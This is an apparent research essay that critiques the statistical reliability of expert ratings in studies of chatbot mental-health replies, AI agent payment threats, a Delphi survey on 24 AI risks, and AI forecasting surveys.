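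Three certified psychiatrists scored every reply on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), using a rubric that described each level. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. They scored the replies independently and did not know which model had written each one.

| Factor | ICC(2,1) | 95% interval | Krippendorff's alpha | Widest gap between psychiatrists' means |
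|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.051 to 0.123 | −0.203 | 1.69 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.087 to 0.247 | −0.014 | 0.82 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.102 to 0.272 | −0.001 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.124 to 0.289 | 0.067 | 0.50 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.158 to 0.252 | −0.024 | 1.25 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.177 to 0.333 | 0.062 | 0.73 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.205 to 0.345 | 0.131 | 0.69 |
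| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.218 to 0.369 | 0.209 | 0.40 |

Every ICC is below 0.40, which is poor by Cicchetti's guidelines. The pooled ICC for all eight factors was 0.269, higher than six of the eight separate ICCs, probably because pooling treats differences between factors as real differences between the things rated. For example, all three psychiatrists scored severity of harm higher than boundaries. This agreement raises the pooled ICC but doesn't help distinguish good replies from bad ones.

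Disagreement was greater on suicide and self-harm than on most other topics. Jafari and colleagues measured it by the average distance of the three psychiatrists' scores from their mean, which was 0.602 of a point for replies about hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but these topics had nearly the highest and lowest disagreement of the ten categories, so chance alone could produce a fairly large gap. The gap is also small in practical terms. The measure is 0.44 when two psychiatrists give the same score and the third is one point away, and typical disagreement on both topics was a little more than that.

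### How much of the disagreement is rater offset

The psychiatrists differed in a consistent direction. Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than Psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and a lower score in 15%. The largest gap was on boundaries, which covers whether a reply makes the AI's limits clear and recommends professional help where needed. A's mean score on that factor was 3.82, B's was 3.54 and C's was 2.13.

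The psychiatrists' scores tended to rise and fall together on all eight factors, if only slightly. The average covariance between raters, which is the numerator of ICC(2,1), was positive for each factor. This contradicts Jafari and colleagues' interpretation of the negative alpha for boundaries as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. Alpha can be negative just because some raters score consistently higher than others. Suppose one rater scores two replies 1 and 2, and another scores them 4 and 5. They agree completely about which reply is better and by how much, but Krippendorff's alpha with squared gaps is −0.35.

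Based on the published means and score counts, offsets account for roughly 34% to 72% of the variance in the boundaries scores, depending mainly on how widely B's scores varied. Removing them would raise the ICC from 0.087 to between 0.13 and 0.31. On the other seven factors, if each psychiatrist's scores had a standard deviation of 0.8, removing offsets would give ICCs between 0.20 and 0.33. So offsets explain the negative alpha and a large part of the disagreement about boundaries, but agreement would probably still be poor without them.

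A single offset per psychiatrist also fits these data poorly. Psychiatrists B and C had similar overall means, 3.76 and 3.64, but C scored 1.41 points lower than B on boundaries and about 0.8 higher on both harm factors. Subtracting each psychiatrist's overall mean would barely change these differences.

The low coefficients may also partly reflect how similar the replies were. The psychiatrists' mean ratings for severity of harm ranged from 3.94 to 4.73, so most replies scored near the safe end of the scale.

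### Incompatible frameworks or an ambiguous rubric

After the ratings, each psychiatrist was interviewed for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A described first asking whether a reply could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a safe but cold reply might put someone off seeking help. Psychiatrist C emphasised cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible clinical frameworks, and that an average of their scores represents none of them.

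C's explanation of the boundaries scores is the best evidence for this. C gave high marks only when a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, and C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. This difference in standards explains the scores well.

But the rubric made that difference hard to avoid. Its level 2 begins with "No disclaimer", while level 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. A reply that recommends a therapist but never mentions being an AI doesn't fully fit either level. C seems to have given more weight to the missing disclaimer and A to the recommendation. If the psychiatrists had rated the disclaimer and the recommendation separately, they might have agreed on both ratings and still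 disagreed about whether an AI must give a disclaimer. That disagreement would be about values, whereas the difference in weighting is a problem with the rubric.

Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. C gave a 2 in 163 (96%) of the 170 cases where A scored boundaries at 4. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, so we would expect about 157 such cases even if C's scores were unrelated to A's.

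Psychiatrist C gave the highest harm scores of the three, but in the rubric a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm. If C followed the rubric, C saw the least harm and was strict only about other things. If C read the scale backwards, the scores contain a mistake that no clinical framework explains. Jafari and colleagues take the scores to mean that C saw the most potential for harm, which would fit C's strictness elsewhere, but neither possibility supports the view that C was consistently severe.

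The interviews can't establish whether different frameworks caused the disagreements, because the researchers conducted them after the scoring to look for explanations, and most people can give a coherent account of their decisions when asked. A stronger test would be to ask a larger group of psychiatrists about their frameworks before they rate anything, then check whether those who share a framework agree more closely. Jafari and colleagues also recommend asking about frameworks in advance. Some replies should appear twice, because each psychiatrist scored each reply only once and we don't know how consistently they would score the same reply.

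### What three raters can establish

With 360 replies, the study shows precisely how these three psychiatrists differed. It also shows that psychiatrists trained on the same rubric can disagree badly, which is what Jafari and colleagues mean when they call it an existence proof.

It is much weaker evidence about psychiatrists in general. The variance of the three offsets on boundaries is 0.82, but an estimate from three people has only two degrees of freedom. If offsets follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the variance among all psychiatrists runs from 0.22 to 32. The upper end is impossible on a five-point scale, so the data don't give a useful upper limit. The narrow intervals around the ICCs don't reflect this uncertainty, because most of their precision comes from the number of replies.

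Three raters are also too few to support the claim that a larger panel wouldn't help. If 0.087 were the true reliability of one psychiatrist's ratings on boundaries, the average rating from 30 psychiatrists would have a reliability of 0.74. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of AI counselling, eight to ten experts rated each transcript. On four measures, the reliability of a single rater, ICC(2,1), was only 0.20 to 0.26, much like the psychiatrists' results, but the coefficients for the experts' average ratings were 0.79 to 0.84.

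### Halo effects

A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression affects scores on separate qualities. Someone who likes a reply may give it higher scores for empathy, correctness and safety without judging each separately. The eight scores would then contain much less information than they appear to.

Jafari and colleagues found that severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, and concluded that the psychiatrists relied on an overall sense of risk. But part of this correlation is built into the rubric, because a reply with no harmful content should score 5 on both factors. Psychiatrist B's scores for empathy and boundaries also correlated at 0.901, which is harder to explain by the rubric. The same correlation was 0.397 for A and 0.051 for C, though C's figure is not very informative because C gave nearly every reply the same score for boundaries.

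A high correlation could also mean that the replies really are good or bad in several ways at once. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, addressed this by measuring residual halo, which is the correlation that remains between a rater's scores after a statistical model accounts for essay quality and rater severity. Raw correlations between traits were 0.54 to 0.74 for human raters, but residual halo was only 0.00 to 0.26. When the researchers analysed human and AI raters together, residual halo for the same people rose to between 0.36 and 0.59, so even this measure depends heavily on the statistical model used. The psychiatrists' raw correlations are consistent with a halo effect, especially for B, but they can't show how large it was.

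### Clinicians with a 30-item form

Another study of AI and mental health found much higher agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) asked six licensed clinicians to judge 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom were at risk of suicide, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 (interval 0.71 to 0.82), compared with a pooled 0.147 for the psychiatrists.

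The clinicians completed a form with 30 specific items rather than choosing a number from 1 to 5. For example, they recorded whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts when needed. Fixed rules then converted their answers into a category for each of five aspects of safety. A single harmful behaviour was enough to put a chatbot in the worst category for that aspect, however good the rest of the conversation was. The clinicians therefore didn't have to decide how to weigh a warm tone against a missing crisis hotline number.

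This is good evidence that clinicians can agree about how chatbots handle suicide risk, but it doesn't show that the form caused the agreement. The conversations also varied more, with 31% of ratings in the best category and 24% in the worst, so there were clear differences to detect. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which developed the rubric, and may have shared habits from their workplace. They also received feedback on their agreement after every 30 conversations, but this probably wasn't the cause, since alpha was already 0.81 for the first 30.

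The three clinicians were unanimous in 75% of cases. In the most common disagreement between two clinicians, one chose the best category and the other the worst.

Narrow questions don't guarantee agreement. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) divided empathic communication into 21 components, but the median weighted kappa between experts was only 0.58. Agreement also depends on what is being judged. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated the same 60 AI replies on several factors. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for how well a reply soothed the user and 0.40 for a factor called "Endorse".

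### Eight raters and a payment protocol

Of these studies, *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) is the most similar to a survey of AI risks. It compiles 48 security threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, a Google standard that lets AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. One rater had scored the severity of each threat, and the researchers wanted to know whether other experts would reach the same results.

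The researchers recruited eight people from universities and industry and selected 25 threats. They split 20 of the threats into two batches of ten and gave each batch to a different group of four raters. All eight people rated the other five threats, which linked the two groups. This design left 40% of the possible ratings missing.

Nobody rated severity directly. For each threat, the raters filled in 11 standard security metrics, such as whether an attack needs the user to do something, and ten factors specific to AI agents, such as whether the agent uses tools. A formula turned the 21 answers into a score from 0 to 10, and the score determined a severity band:

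| Band | Score |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.1–3.9 |
| Medium | 4.0–6.9 |
| High | 7.0–8.9 |
| Critical | 9.0–10.0 |

Two raters' answers led to the same band 92.3% of the time, and 111 of the 120 ratings matched the original rater's band. The main statistic was Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance agreement and is designed to be less sensitive than kappa when most ratings fall into one category. AC2 was 0.984, with a confidence interval from 0.963 to 1.000. The lower end of that interval was well above 0.61, the minimum the researchers had set in advance.

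That target was not demanding. AC2 was weighted by the square of the gap between bands, so a one-band disagreement counted only a ninth as much as one between Low and Critical. Suppose that, on a four-band scale, one rater chose Medium and the other High for every threat, and each took the higher band half the time. They would never agree, yet AC2 would be 0.79, well above 0.61, while Krippendorff's alpha would be close to −1. Aviv and colleagues acknowledge that 0.61 comes from a guideline for kappa and has not been validated as a cut-off for weighted AC2.

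Krippendorff's alpha was 0.802, just above the conventional threshold for relying on data. Its interval ran from 0.520 to 0.978, so the true figure could be well below 0.667, the level below which researchers conventionally discard data. The interval is wide because there were only 25 threats and few disagreements, which makes alpha depend heavily on which threats were included.

Two raters could also disagree about several factors and still produce the same band. Changing one of the ten agent factors from absent to fully present moves the final score by slightly less than half a point, and the Medium band is three points wide. The agreement figures are for the bands, so they don't show how closely the raters' 21 answers matched. However, the high agreement is more impressive because the sample included threats near the boundary of the High band, where a small difference in score can change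 the band.

### When 88% agreement gives a kappa of 0.16

A different problem arises when almost everything being rated belongs in one category. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro score each of 57 treatment plans for fictional rheumatology patients twice, with the same settings. The results therefore measure how consistently the model repeats its own scores, not whether experts agree.

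| Score | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with clinical policy | 84% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Support from evidence | 81% | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Risk level | 88% | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Risk level, meaning how serious the harm would be if a plan were wrong, had the highest exact agreement (88%) and by far the lowest kappa. The model had put 52 of the 57 plans in the highest category. If both runs assigned that category at random at the same rate, they would match about 84% of the time, so 88% is barely better than chance. Kappa is low because the things rated hardly differ, as in the invented panel of D, E and F.

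Both runs called nearly every case high-risk, but the model could not reliably identify the few less serious ones. Researchers who use expert raters face the same problem. *Graph2Counsel* (2026), a study of AI-generated counselling sessions, reports only the percentage of sessions on which experts agreed about safety, because unsafe sessions were too rare for Krippendorff's alpha to be reliable.

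### From existing outputs to future risks

The two studies with high agreement between experts both used narrow questions and fixed rules for combining the answers, while the psychiatrists had to form a broader judgement about each factor. This plausibly explains much of the difference in agreement. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later paper on the rubric that the clinicians used, attributes the agreement between experts and AI judges to narrower questions and a more structured sequence. But the studies also differed in their raters, their subject and how much the items varied. A proper test would have the same experts rate the same replies with both kinds of rubric.

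Narrow questions also move part of the judgement from the raters to whoever designed the scoring. The payment study's formula gives equal weight to standard security metrics and factors specific to AI agents. All eight raters could have thought this weighting was wrong and still produced the same bands, so their high agreement shows only that people can apply the method consistently.

Future risks are harder to rate because experts have to imagine much of what they are judging. Even the psychiatrists, who all read the same text, had to imagine the patient, and B pointed out that each might picture a different one. ICCs were lower for likelihood and severity of harm, which require a prediction, than for relevance, actionability and active listening, which depend more on what the reply contains. The intervals overlap, and most harm scores were near the top of the scale, so this difference is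 only suggestive. But answering a survey about AI in 2035 requires far more prediction than rating a chatbot reply.

Aviv and colleagues removed many of these uncertainties in advance by specifying how each payment system was set up, assuming that demonstrations of the attacks existed, and ignoring any protective measures. Someone rating the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks in general has to make those assumptions themselves. Organisers could instead describe the capabilities of future systems, who has access to them and what safeguards are in place. Experts would probably agree more, but only about the scenario described, and they might still disagree about how likely that scenario is.

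## A panel study: 272 experts rating 24 AI risks

Saeri and colleagues asked for broad predictions of this kind in a survey published in June 2026. Experts estimated how much harm each of 24 AI risks would cause by 2030. The survey was a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November after seeing the panel's results and anonymous written reasons. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

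### Recruitment and questions

The researchers invited people from a database of authors, conference attendees and referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. These two routes led to 826 invitations and 163 completed surveys. The researchers also approached professional networks and published a form on which experts could put themselves forward, so about 40% of the panel probably came through the networks and the form. Everyone needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried about AI than those who don't.

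Experts rated only the risks on which they said they had relevant knowledge. For each one, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was. The guide to the levels covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
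| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments would add no new measures against AI risks, and in "pragmatic mitigations", they would make cost-effective efforts. They also scored, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven types of actor and 14 economic sectors were to each risk, and how responsible each type of actor was for addressing it.

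A risk's severity score is the average of the five levels, weighted by the points an expert gives each. In the example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an online chart of the results, an expert who gives the levels 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points scores the risk at 2.55. The average doesn't show how the points were spread, so an expert who puts all 100 on "substantial" and one who splits them evenly between "negligible" and "catastrophic" both score the risk at 3. It also treats the levels as equally spaced, although moving from level 3 to level 4 can mean going from 99 deaths to a million.

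### The results and their intervals

Under business as usual, the mean probability of catastrophic harm was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. The probability for dangerous capabilities fell from about 22% to 12%, and for competitive dynamics (an AI race that leads developers to release unsafe systems) from about 17% to 7%. These were two of the five risks with the highest severity scores under business as usual. The other three were:

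| Risk | Experts in the field | Mean severity | Mean probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5 |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8 |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1 |

The intervals for these three risks overlap so much that they give little support for ranking one above another. They come from repeatedly resampling the experts, so they show only how much each mean depends on which experts answered.

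The intervals also indicate how much the experts disagreed. If all 84 people in the field of weapons and cyberattacks answered, their probabilities must have had a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. The mean was 21%, so most answers were probably well below it and a minority far above. If the answers followed a beta distribution, a common model for probabilities, the median would have been about 5%. Saeri and colleagues describe a similar pattern in general terms, reporting that experts' severity scores cluster around "substantial" but that experts disagree sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

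These figures are mean probabilities. The experts didn't have to choose a single level, so a mean of 21% doesn't imply that a fifth of them expected a catastrophe. MIT's *Delphi findings*, a web page with charts of the results, wrongly describes the bars for each risk as the percentage of experts who chose "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 probabilities into a chance that at least one catastrophe will happen, because the panel didn't estimate this and the outcomes are likely to be correlated.

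The comparison between scenarios is more reliable, because the same experts rated the same risk in both and their offsets largely cancel. Severity scores fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 of a point. This range is narrow for risks as different as environmental harm and cyberattacks, which may mean that some experts applied a similar discount to every risk. One expert noticed that their estimates had shifted by about five points and wondered how much cognitive bias had contributed to such a round number.

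### What the consensus rule measures

For vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues counted a result as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were equal to it. Consensus has no standard definition. Barrios, Guilera and colleagues (2020), in *Consensus in the Delphi method*, report that Delphi studies have used thresholds from 50% to 97% agreement, with a median of 75%. Saeri and colleagues thought that requiring 90% of experts to choose the same score was too strict, and that accepting an even split across three scores was too lenient. However, their supplement on design choices puts the second threshold at 50%, and the chart captions mention only the first condition.

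Saeri and colleagues call the rule conservative and say that results which meet it reflect "genuine agreement", but the rule doesn't measure reliability. Suppose each expert has a 65% chance of rating any given risk 4 and a 35% chance of rating it 5. In a large panel, the median for every risk would be 4, with all ratings within one point of it and about 65% equal to it, so every risk would reach consensus. But the expected intraclass correlation (ICC) would be zero, because the risks don't differ and one expert's rating doesn't help predict another's.

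Under this rule, a panel can also fail to reach consensus when everyone orders and spaces the risks identically. If half the panel scores three risks 1, 2 and 3 and the other half scores them 3, 4 and 5, the medians are 2, 3 and 4. No expert gave any risk its median score, so no risk reaches consensus.

The coefficient closest to this rule is r_wg, which is also calculated one item at a time and would be 0.89 for the random panel. Both help identify actors that nearly everyone scores alike, but they can't show whether experts distinguish one risk from another.

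Experts can also reach consensus more easily at the end of the scale than in the middle, even when their opinions are equally spread out, because anyone whose opinion lies beyond 5 must still answer 5. When the median vulnerability of an actor was 5, 81% of results reached consensus, compared with 14% when it was 3. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable, but the limit of the scale could also contribute to this difference. Suppose experts' opinions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, and everyone picks the nearest available score. If the distribution is centred on 5, 69% choose 5 and another 24% choose 4, so there is consensus. If it is centred on 3, only 38% choose 3 and 87% are within one point of it, so there is no consensus.

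Saeri and colleagues did not apply the rule to severity because each expert had given a distribution over five levels rather than a single score. Reducing each distribution to one level would have hidden the expert's uncertainty, and the team considered standard consensus thresholds inappropriate for distributions. That is a good reason not to use this rule, but the study's most prominent results therefore have no formal measure of agreement.

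### Who rated which risks

Experts had to give 38 numbers for each risk they rated: ten for severity, 21 for vulnerability and seven for responsibility. Rating all 24 risks would have required 912 numbers per expert. Limiting experts to risks in their own fields cut the average to about 320 and excluded answers from people with no relevant knowledge, but it left most of the rating matrix empty.

Experts claimed knowledge of 2,296 of the 6,528 possible expert-risk pairs, or 35%. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Competitive dynamics had 68. If knowing about one risk were independent of knowing about another, we would expect only 8 or 9 people to have rated both environmental harm and competitive dynamics (34 × 68/272 = 8.5). The true number may be higher, because experts who know about one may be more likely to know about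 the other.

With so little overlap, comparing two risks largely means comparing two groups of people. Experts chose their own fields, and those who chose one field may be more alarmed about AI in general than those who chose another. A difference of only 0.05 of a point in the two groups' average offsets would be enough to put false information level with weapons and cyberattacks. If the researchers had assigned risks at random, this would matter little. Most risks have dozens of raters, so by the formula for incomplete tables in an earlier section, less than 1% of the variance in experts' offsets would count as error.

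A mixed model could estimate those general offsets from the experts who rated several risks. Saeri and colleagues also note that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. The model could not correct for this, because everyone who rated a risk's severity had claimed that risk as a field, so there are no outsiders' ratings for comparison. If all specialists exaggerate equally, the ranking is unaffected, but fewer than 18 risks may belong above 10%. If cybersecurity specialists exaggerate more than privacy specialists, the ranking is wrong too.

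One survey question about risks doesn't have this gap, because all 272 experts saw the full list. They could choose up to three risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). If everyone had picked three at random, about 12.5% of the experts would have chosen each risk. So the panel had preferences, but almost three quarters of the experts left out even the most common choice. The order within the top five is uncertain, since the difference between any two of these percentages has a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 points.

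Three of these five risks are also in the top five for severity. The largest gap between the two rankings that Saeri and colleagues mention is for overreliance on AI, which ranked eighth for concern and 20th for severity. They suggest that experts may find risks outside their own field more salient, or may care about things that the severity scale doesn't capture. The individual answers could help separate these explanations. If the 111 experts who claimed expertise in overreliance chose it as a top concern about as often as the other 161 did, unfamiliarity would not explain the gap.

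### What "severity" had to cover

A single scale for ten kinds of harm treats some very different harms as equally severe, and nobody has established that they are. Level 5 could mean a million deaths, the loss of $100 billion or the end of privacy worldwide. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. An expert who thinks mainly about money could therefore give a risk a high probability of catastrophe while an expert who thinks about deaths gives it a low one, even if they expect the same events.

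The guide describes catastrophic financial loss as "economic collapse" but also gives the figure of $100 billion. Two experts' comments relied on the figure. One wrote that cyberattacks already exceeded the catastrophic threshold, which they took to be $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Another calculated that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society were flourishing. An expert who went by the description would have rejected both examples.

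Experts also differed about what to compare the harm with. One asked whether the survey meant the total harm or the difference from a world without AI, using the example of a flawed test of kidney function that might still be better than the alternative. In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post announcing the study, a reader named Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. Grilo suggested that AI might have become associated with risks that it had not increased.

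Some of the 24 risks cause others, so it is unclear which risk the harm should be counted under. Peter Slattery, who co-authored the study, told MIT Sloan that competitive dynamics are "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to unsafe deployment and other harms. Another rated lack of transparency low because they thought other items on the list covered its consequences better. If both experts had rated governance failure, their scores might have differed widely even if they agreed about what would happen.

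Experts most clearly read the questions differently when they rated AI welfare. They split over whose harm the responsibility question meant, as an earlier section described, and the severity scale had no place for the suffering of an AI system. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that the risk was "nothing" but thought the remaining possibility could involve more suffering than all factory farming. Another expected people who wrongly believed that AI could suffer to make bad decisions that harmed humans. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warn that its low ratings don't show that the risk is unimportant. They still include it when they report that all 24 risks had a catastrophic probability above 5%.

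The researchers used an existing list of risks because it was the most comprehensive available and was designed to avoid overlap. They did not split its categories because that would have made a long survey longer. They tested the severity scale on six experts, who thought aloud as they answered, and raised the lower limit for catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left no level for a loss of $50 billion, but they judged that a sixth level would make the task harder without adding much precision. They kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short so that experts would not anchor on a particular figure or policy. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

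### How experts' ratings of risk and benefit relate

Other research on AI experts suggests that a vaguer question would have been worse. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 possible developments, such as AI making political decisions. Each participant rated 15 of them, chosen at random, for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. The experts filled only 21% of their rating matrix, less than in the Delphi study, but because topics were assigned at random, the topics an expert rated did not depend on that expert's views.

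| Correlation | Experts, across people | Experts, across topics | Public, across people | Public, across topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and benefit | −0.30 | −0.53 | −0.64 | −0.52 |
| Risk and likelihood | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The correlation across people uses each person's average over their 15 topics. For experts' ratings of risk and benefit, it was −0.295, with an interval from −0.45 to −0.12. (The table's caption describes it as a correlation across the 71 topics, but the width of the interval fits 119 people.) Experts who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, but one rating accounted for only 9% of the variance in the other, compared with 41% among the public. A single attitude for or against AI would therefore describe the public's answers much better than the experts'. Part of the experts' correlation may also come from the random draw of topics, because an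 expert who drew several grim topics would average high on risk and low on benefit.

Across topics, the experts' correlation was stronger (−0.53), as in the older research on hazards. So a panel's average risk ratings may partly reflect how useful its experts consider each application. Researchers who want to measure harm alone should ask about defined harms, as Saeri and colleagues did.

The experts' ratings of personal risk are also hard to interpret. On a scale from −100 to 100, they gave AI that destroys humanity a mean risk of 31, well below AI that knows everything about them (74) or AI that criminals misuse (78). They considered the destruction of humanity very unlikely, which may be why they scored it lower. But the question asked only for the "risk of this development", without saying whether to assume it would happen. Asking experts to spread points over levels of harm avoids this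 ambiguity, because they have to state the probability and the harm separately.

### How feedback changes agreement

In the second and third rounds, experts saw charts of the panel's earlier answers, colleagues' comments and summaries of those comments. An AI had written at least some of the summaries. One expert said others' comments had persuaded them to raise their rating of the education sector from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable. Another wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating." The survey also pre-filled experts' previous answers, which saved time but made it easier to leave those answers unchanged.

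Feedback can correct mistakes, such as a misread definition, but it can also produce agreement that adds no information. Suppose the variance between risks is 0.2 and the variance between experts' scores for the same risk is 0.8, so the ICC for one expert is 0.20. Each expert then moves their scores 30% of the way towards the panel's mean for each risk. The variance between experts falls to 0.39, the ICC rises to 0.34, and the interval around each mean becomes 30% narrower. But the means don't change, so they can't have become more accurate.

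People do respond to such feedback in other Delphi studies. Barrios and colleagues analysed five studies in which mental health professionals judged which aspects of functioning were relevant to treating schizophrenia. In the third round, 628 participants saw what percentage of the panel had called each item relevant in the second. They kept 89% of their answers. The percentage calling an item relevant usually rose if it had been at least 75% and usually fell if it had been lower. The odds of a rise were 15 times as high for items at or above 75% as for items below it.

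The findings of Barrios and colleagues support the general claim that feedback affects later answers, but they don't show that 75% is a turning point for a survey with five-point ratings and written arguments. Barrios and colleagues counted a drop in the percentage as weaker consensus, but a drop from 30% to 20% means that more experts agree the item is irrelevant. The organisers had also asked participants to keep the final list as short as possible, which gave them a reason to reject doubtful items. No group answered again without feedback, so some of the changes may have come from second thoughts rather than the feedback.

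People may also change their scores because they try to see a question as others would. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues concluded this in *'Vicarious thinking' was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, based on three studies on which outcomes cancer trials should measure. This can help a panel agree on a list, but it is a problem for tests of agreement because a revised score is then partly an estimate of other people's opinions.

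### Tests that the data allow

The supplement on design choices reports no ICC, Cronbach's alpha or other reliability coefficient. It sets a minimum of ten ratings per risk for stable results, and every risk had more than that. But with a standard deviation of 29 points, the 95% interval around the mean would be about ±18 points for ten ratings and still about ±10 points for 34.

The published means and intervals allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation between risks isn't noise. An analyst could subtract the average squared standard error from the variance of the 24 mean probabilities. This assumes that errors for different risks are unrelated, which is probably false because many experts rated several risks. The estimate also can't separate real differences between risks from differences between the groups that rated them.

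Other tests need each expert's individual answers. A mixed model could estimate an ICC for severity despite the gaps, as long as the analyst treats self-selection as a serious limitation. The model would be worth running separately on the severity scores and the probabilities of catastrophe, since experts could agree on one and not the other. Correlating pairs of experts, which factor analysis requires, is hardly possible because two experts would have rated only 3.3 of the same risks on average if they had chosen their fields independently.

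The vulnerability ratings are much better suited to tests of agreement. Up to 163 experts rated how vulnerable the same 14 sectors are to a lack of transparency, so the table of ratings is almost complete, with gaps where experts answered "don't know". Two experts who rated the same three risks could be compared on 42 sector ratings. An analyst could use these to look for groups of experts who rate the sectors differently, though agreement about sectors wouldn't establish agreement about severity.

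All of these tests should start with the first-round answers from September 2025, before anyone had seen the panel's results. MIT FutureTech's severity chart uses the third round. If the ICC were much higher in the third round than in the first but the means had barely changed, the increase would probably reflect experts moving towards the group.

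## Forecasting surveys: question wording and the spread between experts

Each severity level in that Delphi study covered ten kinds of harm, so experts could easily interpret the same question differently. Forecasting surveys ask about one event or quantity at a time, often with written rules for judging the outcome. This should reduce differences in interpretation, but changes in wording can still shift the answers by decades.

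### Every task or every occupation

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It randomly assigned some of them to forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable, which it defined in almost the same words. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. A year earlier, the corresponding dates were 2060 and 2164. These dates reflect past opinion, but the gap between them still suggests that wording affects how experts answer such questions.

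The forecast date for machines doing every occupation was much later than the date for every task. It should have been no later, since occupations consist of tasks and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two questions, so the groups should have held similar views, and differences of opinion probably don't explain such a large gap. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The one about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, which may have reminded people of obstacles that "every task" did not bring to mind.

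Respondents may have had one underlying belief about AI progress, with each wording shifting their answers by a fairly constant amount, or the two questions may have made them think of different things. Asking the same people both questions, a few weeks apart, would help distinguish these explanations. A strong correlation would suggest one construct with a shift, and a weak one would suggest two constructs or very noisy answers. A reliability coefficient calculated from one version couldn't reveal the effect of wording, because everyone who answered that version saw the same question, and each group could agree perfectly even if the two groups' answers were 69 years apart.

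The survey also had three versions of a question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median probability that future AI advances would cause it was 5%, both with no time limit and "within the next 100 years". The median was 10% in the version where the cause was human inability to control advanced AI, although this is a narrower event than the first and so can't be more probable. The doubling probably exaggerates the effect of the wording. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%, and the three means were closer together, at roughly 14% to 19%.

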